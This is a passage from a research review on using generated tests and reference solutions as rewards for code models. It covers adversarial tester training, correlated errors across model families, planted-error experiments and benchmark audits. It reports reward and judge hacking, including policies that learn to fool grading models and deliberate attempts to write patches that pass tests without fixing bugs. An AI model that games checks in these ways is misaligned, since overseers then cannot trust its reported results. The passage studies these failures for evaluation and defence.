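In the counting task, suppose the tester writes five tests for a program that counts only values below n. The last column assumes that the program passes half of the stored tests.

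| The five tests | V | N | Tester's reward, nothing stored | Tester's reward, H = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None has n in the list | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Two have n in the list, with correct outputs | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.725 |
| Two have n in the list, with misread outputs | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.525 |

In the bottom row, the reference solution corrects the two outputs, so the misread program fails both tests and its reward falls. The coder therefore gets the right signal even when the tester shares its misreading. But that tester earns no extra reward for putting n in the list, and once the store contains tests, doing so lowers its reward. Such a tester can improve through training only if it sometimes predicts the correct output by itself.

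### What the scores show

Wang and colleagues compared Code-A1 with self-play and with ordinary training on the dataset's own tests. The table gives average accuracy on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.21 | 60.84 | 68.35 |
| Dataset's tests | 56.23 | 65.14 | 70.37 |
| Self-play | 55.88 | 64.67 | 70.39 |
| Code-A1 | 56.95 | 66.15 | 70.72 |

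At 7B, Code-A1 leads by only 0.33 points. Each score averages 32 attempts per problem, which reduces random variation from sampling programs but not from training, and the paper reports no repeated training runs. CoVer's repeat runs at this size differed by 0.6 points, though on different benchmarks, so Code-A1's lead could easily be noise.

The lead of 1.0 to 1.5 points at 3B is harder to dismiss. Code-A1 also came first at all three sizes, which would happen about once in 27 tries if the three kinds of training were equally good and the runs independent. Code-A1 probably has a small real benefit, at least for the smaller models.

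The paper calls KodCode's tests human-annotated, but both the tests and the reference solutions are reportedly model-written. If so, Code-A1 matched model-written tests, and its anchor is also a model-written program.

The researchers then removed parts of the method, using the 1.5-billion-parameter models:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full Code-A1 | 56.95 |
| Tester writes inputs only | 56.59 |
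| No Mistake Book | 55.78 |
| Tester can't see the program | 55.00 |

When neither tester could see the programs, the separate tester produced a worse coder than self-play did (55.00 against 55.88). Separate weights alone therefore brought no gain in this experiment. They seem to help by making it safer to show the tester the code.

In one example, a program had to find all distinct sets of three numbers with a given sum, but it could return the same set more than once. It passed the dataset's tests and the untrained tester's tests. The trained tester exposed the bug with lists that had many repeated values, such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1].

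Removing the tester's expected outputs lowered the coder's score by only 0.36 points, since the reference solution supplied them. The tester's performance dropped much more, because it no longer practised predicting outputs. On a separate benchmark, its test accuracy with five samples fell to 11.2%, below the original model's 16.3%.

At 7B, the full method raised the accuracy of a single test only from 27.7% to 36.8%, so most tests would still have been wrong without correction. Code-A1's gains therefore come from combining a separate tester with a reference solution, and its experiments don't include a separate tester without one. Wang and colleagues list the dependence on a reference solution as a limitation and suggest that agreement among several programs might replace it, which would bring back the problem of shared mistakes.

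The balance between validity and difficulty in the tester's reward also mattered. Rewarding only validity led the tester to settle on trivial tests. With a reward for difficulty alone, training became unstable and the tester found hard tests mostly by chance.

### Fixed tests

Another experiment in the Code-A1 study is closer to freezing the test writer. Wang and colleagues had different testers each write one set of tests, then trained a new 1.5-billion-parameter coder on each fixed set.

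| Source of the fixed tests | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dataset ("human annotation") | 56.23 |
| Untrained tester | 55.40 |
| Tester fine-tuned on the dataset's tests | 56.22 |
| Tester trained with Code-A1 | 56.75 |

The coder trained on fixed tests from the trained tester did almost as well as the one trained with a tester that kept adapting (56.95). So most of the benefit came from better tests rather than from the tester adapting to the coder. But training lasted only 111 steps and covered each problem just three times, so the coder had little opportunity to learn the gaps in a fixed set of tests.

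The paper doesn't say whether a reference solution was used to correct these fixed tests. One probably was, because the untrained tester's tests were only about 18% accurate on the separate benchmark, yet they raised the coder's score by more than four points. But a coder could also learn something from a mostly wrong test set, provided its programs didn't share the mistakes. A wrong expected output that no program matches lowers every program's pass rate equally, and GRPO subtracts the group's average.

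### RLAC and the frozen critic

In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested freezing more directly. Their policy competes with a critic, a second model that reads each program and proposes an input that might make it fail. The critic doesn't predict the output. Instead, a separate validator runs the program and a reference solution on the input. If the outputs match, the program gets a reward of 1 and the critic gets 0. If they differ, the critic gets 1 and the program 0. The critic also gets 0 if its input is invalid.

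With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct as the policy, RLAC raised average accuracy over nine benchmark scores from 55.1 to 56.6. Training on AceCoder's fixed tests reached 55.9. RLAC used about 2,000 problems and 192,000 test runs, compared with about 22,000 problems and 7.86 million test runs for the fixed tests.

Wu and colleagues then repeated the training with a frozen critic. Over three rounds, the share of its proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the share for a critic that kept training stayed above 39%. Some of the decline is expected because a better policy makes fewer errors. But the trained critic faced a policy that had improved more and still found errors in it, so the frozen critic must have been missing some.

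The effect on coding accuracy was small. The policy's HumanEval score rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the frozen critic, a gain of one problem out of 164, and to 93.3% with the trained critic, a gain of three.

A similar experiment with short biographies shows more clearly how a policy can exploit a frozen critic. The critic picked out a claim likely to be false, and the validator checked it against Wikipedia.

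| Critic | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Frozen | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Trained | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

The frozen critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts, partly because the policy stated fewer facts. With the trained critic, the number of correct facts rose.

Opposed rewards did not help without a reliable validator. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts fell to 0.607, below its starting point.

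The results for fixed tests and frozen critics don't necessarily conflict. A fixed test set checks each program on every input in the set, while RLAC's critic picks only two inputs per program. It may therefore be easier for a policy to avoid the errors a frozen critic usually tests for than to pass every test in a fixed set.

### How external is the validator?

Training does not change RLAC's validator, but the validator's mistakes may not be independent of the policy's. AceCoder's data has no reference solutions, so Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct write them and kept those that passed the dataset's own model-written tests. The same Qwen model was the starting policy in one of their two coding experiments.

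If the reference solution treated "at most n" as "less than n" and none of the dataset's tests had n in the list, the solution would pass the filter. When the critic later proposed a list containing n, a correct program would fail and a program with the same mistake would pass. A better critic would cause more of these wrong verdicts because it would find such lists more often.

One of the paper's examples depends on such a question of interpretation. The task was to resize a drawing canvas and fill the new area with empty pixels, but the program returned a blank canvas. The untrained critic tested it with an empty canvas, which did not expose the mistake, while the trained critic enlarged a filled one. The filled canvas exposes the mistake only if the reference solution keeps the existing pixels.

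Other adversarial systems also rely on a reference. UTRL trains a test writer and a code writer against each other. In *RM -RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) report that UTRL enabled a small Qwen model to write better tests than GPT-4.1. The review *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) notes that UTRL's training uses reference programs as well as sampled ones. *ATGen* (2025) trains only the test writer. GPT-4o-mini supplies faulty programs for the test writer to expose, a reference solution checks the expected outputs, and human-written tests confirm that the programs are faulty.

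In RLAC, and mostly in Code-A1, the learned test writer finds useful inputs, while a reference solution determines the right answer. This addresses the weakness of the datasets discussed earlier, whose generators might never put n in the list. It doesn't show how well a test writer would perform if it also had to determine the answers.

### Do different families make different mistakes?

A wrong program passes a wrong test when both contain the same mistake. On problems that the policy gets wrong, the chance of a matching wrong test is roughly:

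(chance that the writer is also wrong) × (chance that it makes the same mistake, if wrong)

A test writer from another model family can make fewer mistakes overall or repeat the policy's mistake less often when it is wrong. If it is wrong on half of its tests for these problems and makes the policy's mistake in 40% of those cases, 20% of its tests will support the policy's error. A more accurate writer could also reach 20%, even if its mistakes were no less similar to the policy's.

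*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong, using two large sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33.3% |

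In a regression on the Hugging Face data, the estimated rate of matching errors is about 54% for models of average accuracy that share a developer and an architecture, and about 40% for those that share neither. Switching to a family with a different developer and architecture therefore removes about a quarter of the matching errors, but the rate is still three times what random choice would give.

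Accuracy also matters. On Helm, the estimated rate is about 13.5 points higher when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2.2 points higher when they share a developer. Two strong models from different companies may therefore agree on more of their mistakes than two average models from the same company. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

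Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models it tested missed 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in a harder multiple-choice set. If the models had guessed at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. Some of these questions may have wrong answer keys, which could explain why the models agreed.

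These rates don't carry over directly to code. Coding slips should match less often, because a program can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice question, which offers only a few wrong answers, some of them written to be tempting. But a phrase like "at most n" has few plausible readings, so misreadings may match at rates closer to those of multiple-choice errors.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it shared some of their wrong answers. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. A frozen test writer could have the same problem during training, with its wrong tests increasingly penalising correct programs as the policy overtook it.

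### When answers that fool one judge fool another

Correlated errors between untrained models may understate the risk, because training can push a policy towards mistakes that its grader accepts. Some evidence for this comes from experiments in which language models judge whether an answer is correct without seeing a reference solution or any tests.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems with such judgments as the reward. The judge passed more and more answers while accuracy stayed flat. Judges from other model families also accepted the wrong answers, so checking with one of them may not reveal the problem.

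*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that transfer depended on the judge used in training. Tricks learned against two larger judges from one family partly fooled a small Llama judge, with scores of 0.07 to 0.36 on the paper's measure of hacking. Tricks learned against the smallest judge hardly transferred, with scores of 0.05 and −0.18. This may be because a weak judge accepts crude tricks that other models detect, while fooling a stronger judge takes errors that look convincing to most models.

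Test writers should be harder to fool in this way, because a program passes a test by returning the right output, however convincing its code looks. This protection is weaker when the test writer reads the code, as in Code-A1 and RLAC, because misleading comments or variable names could steer it away from the inputs that would expose a bug. Opposed rewards should train the test writer to resist this, but a frozen test writer can't adapt.

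RLAC comes close to a direct comparison between families, although it varies the model that writes the reference solutions and not the test writer. The trained policy averaged 56.5 with reference solutions from GPT-4o and 56.6 with those from the Qwen model, so changing the family made almost no difference. Similarly, in the PGS experiment, using a Tester from another family didn't improve repairs.

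The comparison is weaker than it looks because the reference solutions had to pass the dataset's tests, so they could differ only on inputs those tests missed. Correcting a few misreadings would also barely change average accuracy on general benchmarks. A more informative experiment would use equally accurate test writers from different families and count how often each repeats a known mistake of the policy.

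The test writer may not need to come from a different model family. In the experiment by Chauhan and colleagues, the independent answer key came from the same base model as the policy, without the planted misreading.

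## Planted-error experiments: which mistakes an independent answer key removes

Chauhan and colleagues planted two mistakes in a model to follow each one through training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, to read "at most n" as "below n" and to count from zero in "the k-th smallest". For the list [3, 5, 5, 8] with k = 1, the right answer is 3, but counting from zero gives 5. They then trained the model on tasks it wrote itself and compared different sources for the answer key.

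### The training loop

The fine-tuning examples either stated a misreading in words or implemented it in a program. The strong version used 500 examples of each kind per misreading, and the weak version used 100. The model misread "at most n" in 92% of samples after the strong version and 75% after the weak one. It misread "the k-th smallest" in at least 99% of samples after either version.

Each round of training had five steps:

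1. The model gets 3,000 requests for tasks, about 15% of them for each misread phrase. For each task it writes a one-sentence specification, a program that implements it, and a call with a particular input.
2. An answer key supplies the output for that call.
3. The model predicts the output eight times, seeing only the specification and the call.
4. Software discards the task if none of the predictions match the key, or if all of them do.
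5. The model trains on up to two of the matching predictions, including the reasoning that led to them.

This method, expert iteration, differs from GRPO in that it ignores wrong answers instead of making them less likely.

In one version of the experiment, the answer key was the output of the model's own program. In another, the key was the output of a second program, written for the same specification by the original Qwen3-4B-Base, which did not have the planted misreadings. In a control version, the model trained on no tasks about either phrase.

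The loop trains the model to predict outputs, so it doesn't show directly what would happen to programs that a policy writes for a reward.

### Three conditions for a correction

For a task to correct a mistake directly, it has to meet three conditions:

- The task touches the mistake, meaning that the right answer and the misread answer differ. The list [3, 5, 5, 8] does this with n = 5 but not with n = 6.
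- The key contradicts the mistake. With n = 5, the key must be 3. If it is 1, training reinforces the misreading, and if it is 2, training only adds noise.
- The model sometimes gives the right answer. At least one of the eight predictions must be 3, or there is nothing to train on.

When the answer key repeats the mistake, the result resembles training on a wrong majority vote. According to *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), such training sharpens the model's initial preferences.

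A mistake can also change when no task meets all three conditions, because training on other tasks changes the same parameters. Counting the tasks that meet the conditions therefore shows whether a direct correction is possible, but it doesn't predict how fast the mistake will disappear.

### The model's own code and an independent program

In all 1,302 "at most" tasks the researchers checked from three rounds, the model's own program produced the misread count. The table shows how often the model answered correctly after three rounds of training, on separate test questions where n was in the list.

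| Run | Before training | Key from own program | No tasks on the phrase | Key from independent program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, first seed | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Strong, second seed | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Weak, first seed | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Weak, second seed | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

The experiment's design made it almost certain that the model's own code would fail, because the fine-tuning had taught the model to write programs with this misreading. Chauhan and colleagues point this out.

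The independent key worked in all four runs. If the key made no difference, it would still come out ahead in all four about once in 16 tries, so the consistency alone is modest evidence. The size of the gap is more persuasive, because no other run ended above 0.04. But results with the key ranged from 0.23 to 0.58, so one run of such an experiment can establish little about the size of the effect. In the first strong run, three more rounds raised the rate to 0.88.

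The independent program crashed on 6% to 12% of the "at most" tasks in the rounds the researchers audited, usually because it treated plain numbers as objects with a price. These crashes did no harm, since no prediction matched them and the tasks dropped out.

A bigger reservation is that the original model wrote the independent program, and the researchers knew it rarely misread "at most n" because they had added the misreading themselves. Someone training a real policy doesn't know which mistakes it makes, let alone which other model is free of them, and models from different families share many errors. The result is therefore an upper bound on what an independent key can do.

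Measuring the correction only by the drop in misread answers can suggest partial success where there was none. In the weak control runs, misread answers fell from 75% to 61% and 71% without any relevant training, but other wrong answers replaced them.

### Faults copied from code into tests

A similar problem arises in ordinary software testing when a model sees a faulty program before it writes the tests. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026), cited by Chauhan and colleagues, reports that such tests catch 14% of faults, compared with 25% for tests written independently. For each task, drawn from HumanEval+, MBPP or BigCodeBench, models wrote ten programs, and the researchers kept one wrong program that failed the fewest of the benchmark's tests, and never more than half.

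Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, then wrote tests, either in the same conversation as the faulty program or in a new one that contained only the task description. A test caught the fault if the faulty program failed it and the reference solution passed it. Every model did worse in the same conversation as the faulty program, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

Tests written from the description alone caught more faults than the other tests, even though in many cases they reached the faulty behaviour less often. Line coverage and the number of tests didn't explain the gap. The most likely explanation is the expected outputs, though the researchers didn't measure their accuracy directly. A model that has just seen a program counting the values below n may well choose the list [3, 5, 5, 8] and n = 5, and then expect 1, as the program would return.

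Better prompting didn't solve the problem. Models that saw the code and then summarised it, reasoned step by step or checked their own tests caught 13 to 16 points fewer faults than models that saw only the description. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) gives a more hopeful example, where a description generated from the buggy code led to a test that caught the bug. This can work only if the description recovers what the code was meant to do, for instance from the names in it.

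In the 25% figure, "independent" means only that the model started a new conversation. Its tests still missed three-quarters of the faults, which the researchers had chosen to be hard to catch. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that handing the tests to a second agent helps only if that agent doesn't adopt the first agent's interpretation, for example by reading its code.

Two earlier studies suggest the same thing. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) used 24 Java projects and found that models' expected outputs mostly described what the code did instead of what it should do. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed models a HumanEval task with a program. The models' tests were correct 80.4% of the time when the program was correct, and 57.1% of the time when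 it was wrong. The study also found that models were less easily misled by code they had written themselves, so the effect may be weaker when one model writes both the code and the tests.

Faults copied into tests can stay in a project for a long time. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, put small faults into 145 past changes to three Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the changed code. Between 8% and 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so fixing the fault would make them fail. Only 2% to 5% caught the fault. Part of this imbalance arises because the method, like similar tools, revises a test until it passes on the current code. Between 83% and 91% of the tests that protected a fault still did so at the end of the project history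 studied.

The pattern also appears in systems that revise code against their own tests. *TDD-Agent* (2026) reports that in most of its failures, the final program passed the agent's tests but failed the project's held-out tests.

### Mistakes about what code does

Running code can correct a mistake when the code itself defines the right answer. Chauhan and colleagues tested this with two mistakes that Qwen3-4B-Base made on its own, without planting. Python rounds ties to the nearest even number, so 54.5 becomes 54, but the model often answered 55. In division with negative numbers, Python rounds the quotient down, so −7 divided by 2 gives −4 with a remainder of 1, but the model tended to round towards zero and answer −3 with a remainder of −1.

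For these tasks, the model wrote a short program, stated what it would print, and then predicted the output from the program text. The table gives the share of samples with the typical wrong answer after three rounds, for two seeds.

| Answer key | Rounding | Division |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.61 / 0.62 | 0.41 / 0.42 |
| Output from running the program | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.10 / 0.06 |
| Model's stated output, kept only if running the program confirms it | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.05 / 0.17 |
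| Model's stated output, unchecked | 0.67 / 0.42 | 0.36 / 0.23 |
| No tasks that touch the mistake | 0.37 / 0.56 | 0.33 / 0.39 |

These mistakes arose naturally, so the result is less artificial than the one from the planted misreadings. It also fits the output-prediction experiment by Pu and colleagues, where a filter based on running the code kept self-play stable. The unchecked key helped somewhat because the model's stated outputs were mixed. On the rounding tasks in the first round of one run, 22 were right, 14 contained the mistake and 24 were wrong in some other way.

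### Why the "k-th smallest" error survived

For "the k-th smallest", the independent key was right on 395 of 428 checkable tasks in the first round of the first strong run. The mistake still hardly changed, because the model almost never produced an answer that matched the key.

If each prediction is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of eight is right is:

1 − (1 − p)^8

This is 34% when p is 5%, about 8% when p is 1%, and 0.8% when p is 0.1%. A model that makes a mistake nearly every time therefore gets almost no training data that could correct it. In the first strong run, the number of tasks that survived the filter developed like this:

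| Phrase | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "At most n" | 9 | 38 | 76 | 114 | 83 | 31 |
| "The k-th smallest" | 1 | 3 | 14 | 15 | 12 | 28 |

Each small improvement on "at most n" let more tasks through, which helped the next round, but the share of misread answers for "the k-th smallest" fell only from 100% to 96% over six rounds.

The misreading did start to decline in one other six-round run, where it fell to 61%. When the decline began, the model had trained on only eight "k-th smallest" tasks, two of which had the misread answer as their key. A nearly identical run showed no such decline in its four rounds, and the researchers don't know why.

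The original model, which was chosen to write the answer key, sometimes made this mistake too. Even without a planted error, it counted from zero on 5% to 8% of these tasks in the strong runs and on 26% to 34% in the weak runs, where the specifications were worded differently.

GRPO has the same weakness when all eight answers are wrong. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked 64,000 problems with eight attempts per step and found many for which the model went a long time without a correct attempt. Extra training doesn't reliably fix this. In *POPE* (2026), a related 4-billion-parameter model trained for a long time on problems it mostly couldn't solve and earned any reward on only about 6% of them. Methods that encourage more varied attempts did no better. Both papers give the model outside help during training, such as hints. Chauhan and colleagues expect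 that hints, more samples or a worked demonstration could get a correction started, but they didn't test this.

### New errors next to the old one

The model that learned to count n when it was in the list also began to make a new mistake. When n was absent, it counted the next value above the limit. In one sample, it listed 17 among the prices that are "at most 16".

The training tasks couldn't rule this out. Consider a rule that counts every value below n and also the nearest value at or above n. For the list [3, 5, 5, 8], it gives these answers:

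| Limit | Correct count | Old misreading | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| n = 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The new rule is right whenever n is in the list. Across all runs with the independent key, the model wrote 10,924 "at most" tasks, and only four had a list without n.

On lists without n, the share of answers that were too high rose in the first strong run from 7% to 38% after three rounds and to 46% after six. In the other three runs it reached 18% to 24% after three rounds. It never exceeded 7% with the other keys. The error was most common when the list contained n + 1. It never occurred when no value was above the limit, so the model wasn't adding one to every answer. In the weak runs, though, this rule accounted for only about a third to a half of the answers that were too high.

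One-sided tasks may not be the only cause. The loop selects predictions by their final answer, so it can keep a solution that counts wrongly but reaches the right number by luck. The researchers could parse the reasoning in 840 of the "at most" solutions used for training. In 95 of them, the model listed a value above the limit and still reached the right total. In 241, it began by stating the old misreading. The planted examples, which always had n in the list, may also have taught the model to expect it there. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

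Something similar happened with remainders. In the tasks that corrected the old mistake, the right remainder always equaled the model's wrong answer plus the divisor, as in −1 + 2 = 1. After training on the programs' actual output, the model sometimes added the divisor even when the division was exact and the remainder should have been 0, giving 9 as the remainder of −90 divided by 9. This error also grew in one of the two control runs, so training on corrected tasks isn't its only source. The rounding correction had a side effect in only one of two seeds.

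Test questions that cover only the original mistake would not reveal any of this. On those questions, the first strong run ended at 88% correct. But on 50 lists without n, where the old misreading gives the right count, correct answers fell from 37 to 23, taking the model's single most likely answer for each list.

### A generator that rewrites the question

As a remedy, Chauhan and colleagues tried to train on lists that don't contain n by changing half of the "at most" requests to ask for such lists. The researchers could check 2,061 of the tasks the model wrote in response, over nine rounds in two runs, and every list contained n.

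The model often changed the specification instead. Sometimes it added the condition that n doesn't appear in the list, and then supplied a list in which it did. In other tasks it redefined the count to exclude values equal to the limit. The independent program followed the altered specification, so its key matched the misreading. In the second run, this happened on 459 of 1,382 tasks, or about a third.

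The researchers had assumed that if the two programs gave the same answer, n must be absent from the list, and they noticed the mistake too late. In the second run, they kept those tasks for training even when all eight predictions matched the key, so each round included 51 to 83 tasks that rewarded the misread count. After three rounds, the model was right on 10% of the questions with n in the list, compared with 58% and 28% in the ordinary strong runs. The requests had also displaced some useful tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

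Planting the error explains why the planted model never left out n, but not why it rewrote the specification. When the original model got the same requests in a single round without training, it left out n in 46 of 170 checkable tasks (27%). In the other 124, it added a condition or a redefinition about half the time, roughly as often as the planted model did. Neither model added conditions or redefinitions like these when the request didn't mention an absent limit.

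The same failure can occur in systems where one model writes both the problem and its reference solution. A short script could avoid it here, because checking whether n is in a list doesn't require interpreting the specification. The script could also write the missing cases. Chauhan and colleagues propose both, but no one has tested whether either would remove the new counting error.

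## Audits: errors in human-written tests and reference solutions

Human-written tests and reference solutions don't change when a policy trains against them, but they can be wrong from the start. Several audits in 2026 found more errors than would be expected from the benchmarks' reputations.

### How an audit works

An auditor can find false positives by running the tests on wrong programs and looking for any that pass. People or a model can write these programs, or mutation can generate them by making small automatic changes to a correct program. In the counting task, one such change turns "less than or equal to n" into "less than n". This produces the program that misreads the task, even if nobody thought of that misreading. If that program passes, the tests need a list that contains n.

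To find false negatives, the auditor runs correct programs that differ from the reference solution. A counting function might sort the list first, or give its helper functions other names. Tests that reject such a program are checking for something the task doesn't require.

In both cases, the hard part is deciding whether a program is correct. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why neither the task description nor the reference solution is enough by itself. A model that writes tests from the description may get the expected outputs wrong. Tests written from the reference may reject valid solutions because they demand details that the description leaves open. In the paper's method, a model writes tests from the description and keeps those that the reference passes. Another model then checks that the description requires the behaviour they test. Across five benchmarks of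 software tasks, these tests rejected 1,545 of 4,487 solutions (34.4%) that had passed the official tests.

The number of errors an audit finds depends heavily on its standard of proof. Rajan reports that TestJack rejected 43.5% of the passing solutions on DeepSWE, one of the five benchmarks. Rajan's own audit of DeepSWE 1.1 confirmed only 12 wrong patches (sets of changes to existing code) among the 1,344 that passed, or 0.9%. In that audit, 542 patches behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement. Two models both judged 47 of these wrong, and 12 remained after a stricter review. Rajan calls the 12 a lower bound. The two audits also covered different models and attempts, but much of the gap probably comes from how each audit decided that a solution was wrong.

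TestJack also depends on the reference being correct. If the reference for the counting task contained the misreading, the method would discard every test whose expected count was right. Finding that kind of error requires a second solution or a person to check the reference, which is how the EvalPlus study found logic errors in HumanEval's references.

### Wrong patches that pass

Rajan's main audit covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each with the developers' fix and tests. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. It had up to three rounds, and the prompts in later rounds included the reasons earlier patches had failed.

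In the first version of the paper, 14 of the 49 tasks accepted such a patch. Rajan later compared the patches with the developers' fixes and found that three of those tasks had accepted only the correct fix. That left 11 tasks, or 22.4% of the 49. Eight tasks, or 16.3%, accepted a patch that a human reader labelled as a hack.

A stronger attacker can get wrong patches past the tests on more tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 28 of the 49 tasks in one run, but it had seen 30 lines of the correct fix. Without those lines, its success rate was 32.0%, which is more relevant to training because a policy doesn't see the fix either. The sample is also narrow, with tasks from only two of the benchmark's 12 repositories.

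Rajan ran a smaller audit of R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks. Four of 16 tasks accepted a patch meant to be wrong, but the patches weren't saved, so nobody can check whether any of them were correct.

The first version also cited, as evidence for its flags, that success rates across 134 models were 14.1 points higher on the flagged tasks than on other tasks of similar difficulty. A gap like this can't validate an audit, because tasks that are easy to pass with a wrong patch tend to be easy to pass in general. Randomly chosen tasks also produce a gap that large 8% of the time, and removing the three mistaken flags cut it to 7.6 points.

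### Repairing weak tests

In Rajan's repair procedure, a model writes a new test meant to catch the wrong patch. Software then runs the test on the developers' fix. Most of the new tests failed on that fix (see the first section). A model then judges whether the tests that passed would block the wrong patch.

Those judgments were unreliable. When the procedure skipped the run on the developers' fix, the judge counted seven of eight weak tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. With that step included, the judge counted five as repaired, and running the tests confirmed two. The second comparison is less fair to the procedure because a file mix-up had aimed most of those tests at different patches. Across all runs, 61 of the judge's verdicts that a test blocked a patch could be checked by running the tests, and 31 were correct.

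Newer versions of the procedure run the test on the wrong patch instead of asking a judge. A repair counts only if the new test passes on the reference and fails on the patch it targets. Rajan identified 324 wrong fixes that had earned a reward in SWE-smith, a public training dataset, and wrote a valid test for 290 of them. Models alone classified these fixes as wrong, and no test is known to block any patch other than the one it was written for.

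### Correct solutions that fail

OpenAI's audits mostly found the opposite error. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138:

- 35.5% had tests that demand a particular implementation.
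- 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description doesn't mention.
- 5.1% had other problems.

That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The audit gives no error rate for the other 362. Checking the tasks that a model fails is a good way to find false negatives, but it tends to miss weak tests because they are easy to pass. This audit and Rajan's therefore targeted different errors, and their percentages aren't comparable.

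In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions. A correct fix that uses any other name fails at import, before any test runs. In another task, the developers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three fixes even though the description covers only one. Three experts had reviewed every task when OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024, so even careful human screening can miss errors like these.

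When used as a reward, such tests favour models that remember the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't ask for, and the model recalled in its reasoning when the real project had introduced it.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited its 731 public tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Model-based investigators, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of all 731). Teams of five engineers per task judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). The 59.4% above isn't directly comparable because it applies only to a subset of tasks. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. Nobody reviewed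 the 445 unflagged tasks as closely, so errors the filter missed aren't counted.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair of the same 731 tasks. In the last round, model-based audits flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the flags and rejected them for 45 tasks. The finished version repairs 391 tasks and drops 89, leaving 642. Many of the repairs fixed the grading software rather than the tests or instructions, but in 141 of the repaired or dropped tasks, the main problem was a test that required something the instructions never stated.

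A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the reference, checked each repair to the instructions by solving the task from the new text. The repair was kept only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is a good check for false negatives but does little about false positives, and the engineers added almost no new tests. When Rajan attacked 100 of the 642 repaired tasks, 23 still accepted a wrong patch. One of those patches was supposed to rewrite database queries in general, but was just a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

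### Training on weak tests and on stronger ones

None of these audits shows what happens when a policy trains on flawed tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three human-written tests each. MBPP+ adds about 105 generated tests per exercise, whose expected outputs come from a reference solution.

Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 exercises for 400 steps. The versions differed only in whether a program earned its reward by passing the original tests or the extra tests, and each ran with five random seeds. Zhang then scored both on 292 held-out problems from MBPP and HumanEval, using only the extra tests.

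Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main analysis before seeing the results. It tested whether training on the weak tests would lower held-out accuracy by as much as 1.5 points. The models trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher, and the upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5-point margin.

This result rules out a large loss, but not a loss of 0.75 points. A loss of that size would matter, because it would be more than a third of the roughly 2 points that training added to held-out accuracy.

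Zhang also tried to predict where the weak tests would reward wrong programs. Before training, the untrained model wrote 16 programs per exercise. An exercise's leakiness was the share of programs passing the original tests that failed the extra ones. During training, Zhang measured the same share among rewarded programs. The two had a rank correlation of 0.80, and the pattern held in two other model families:

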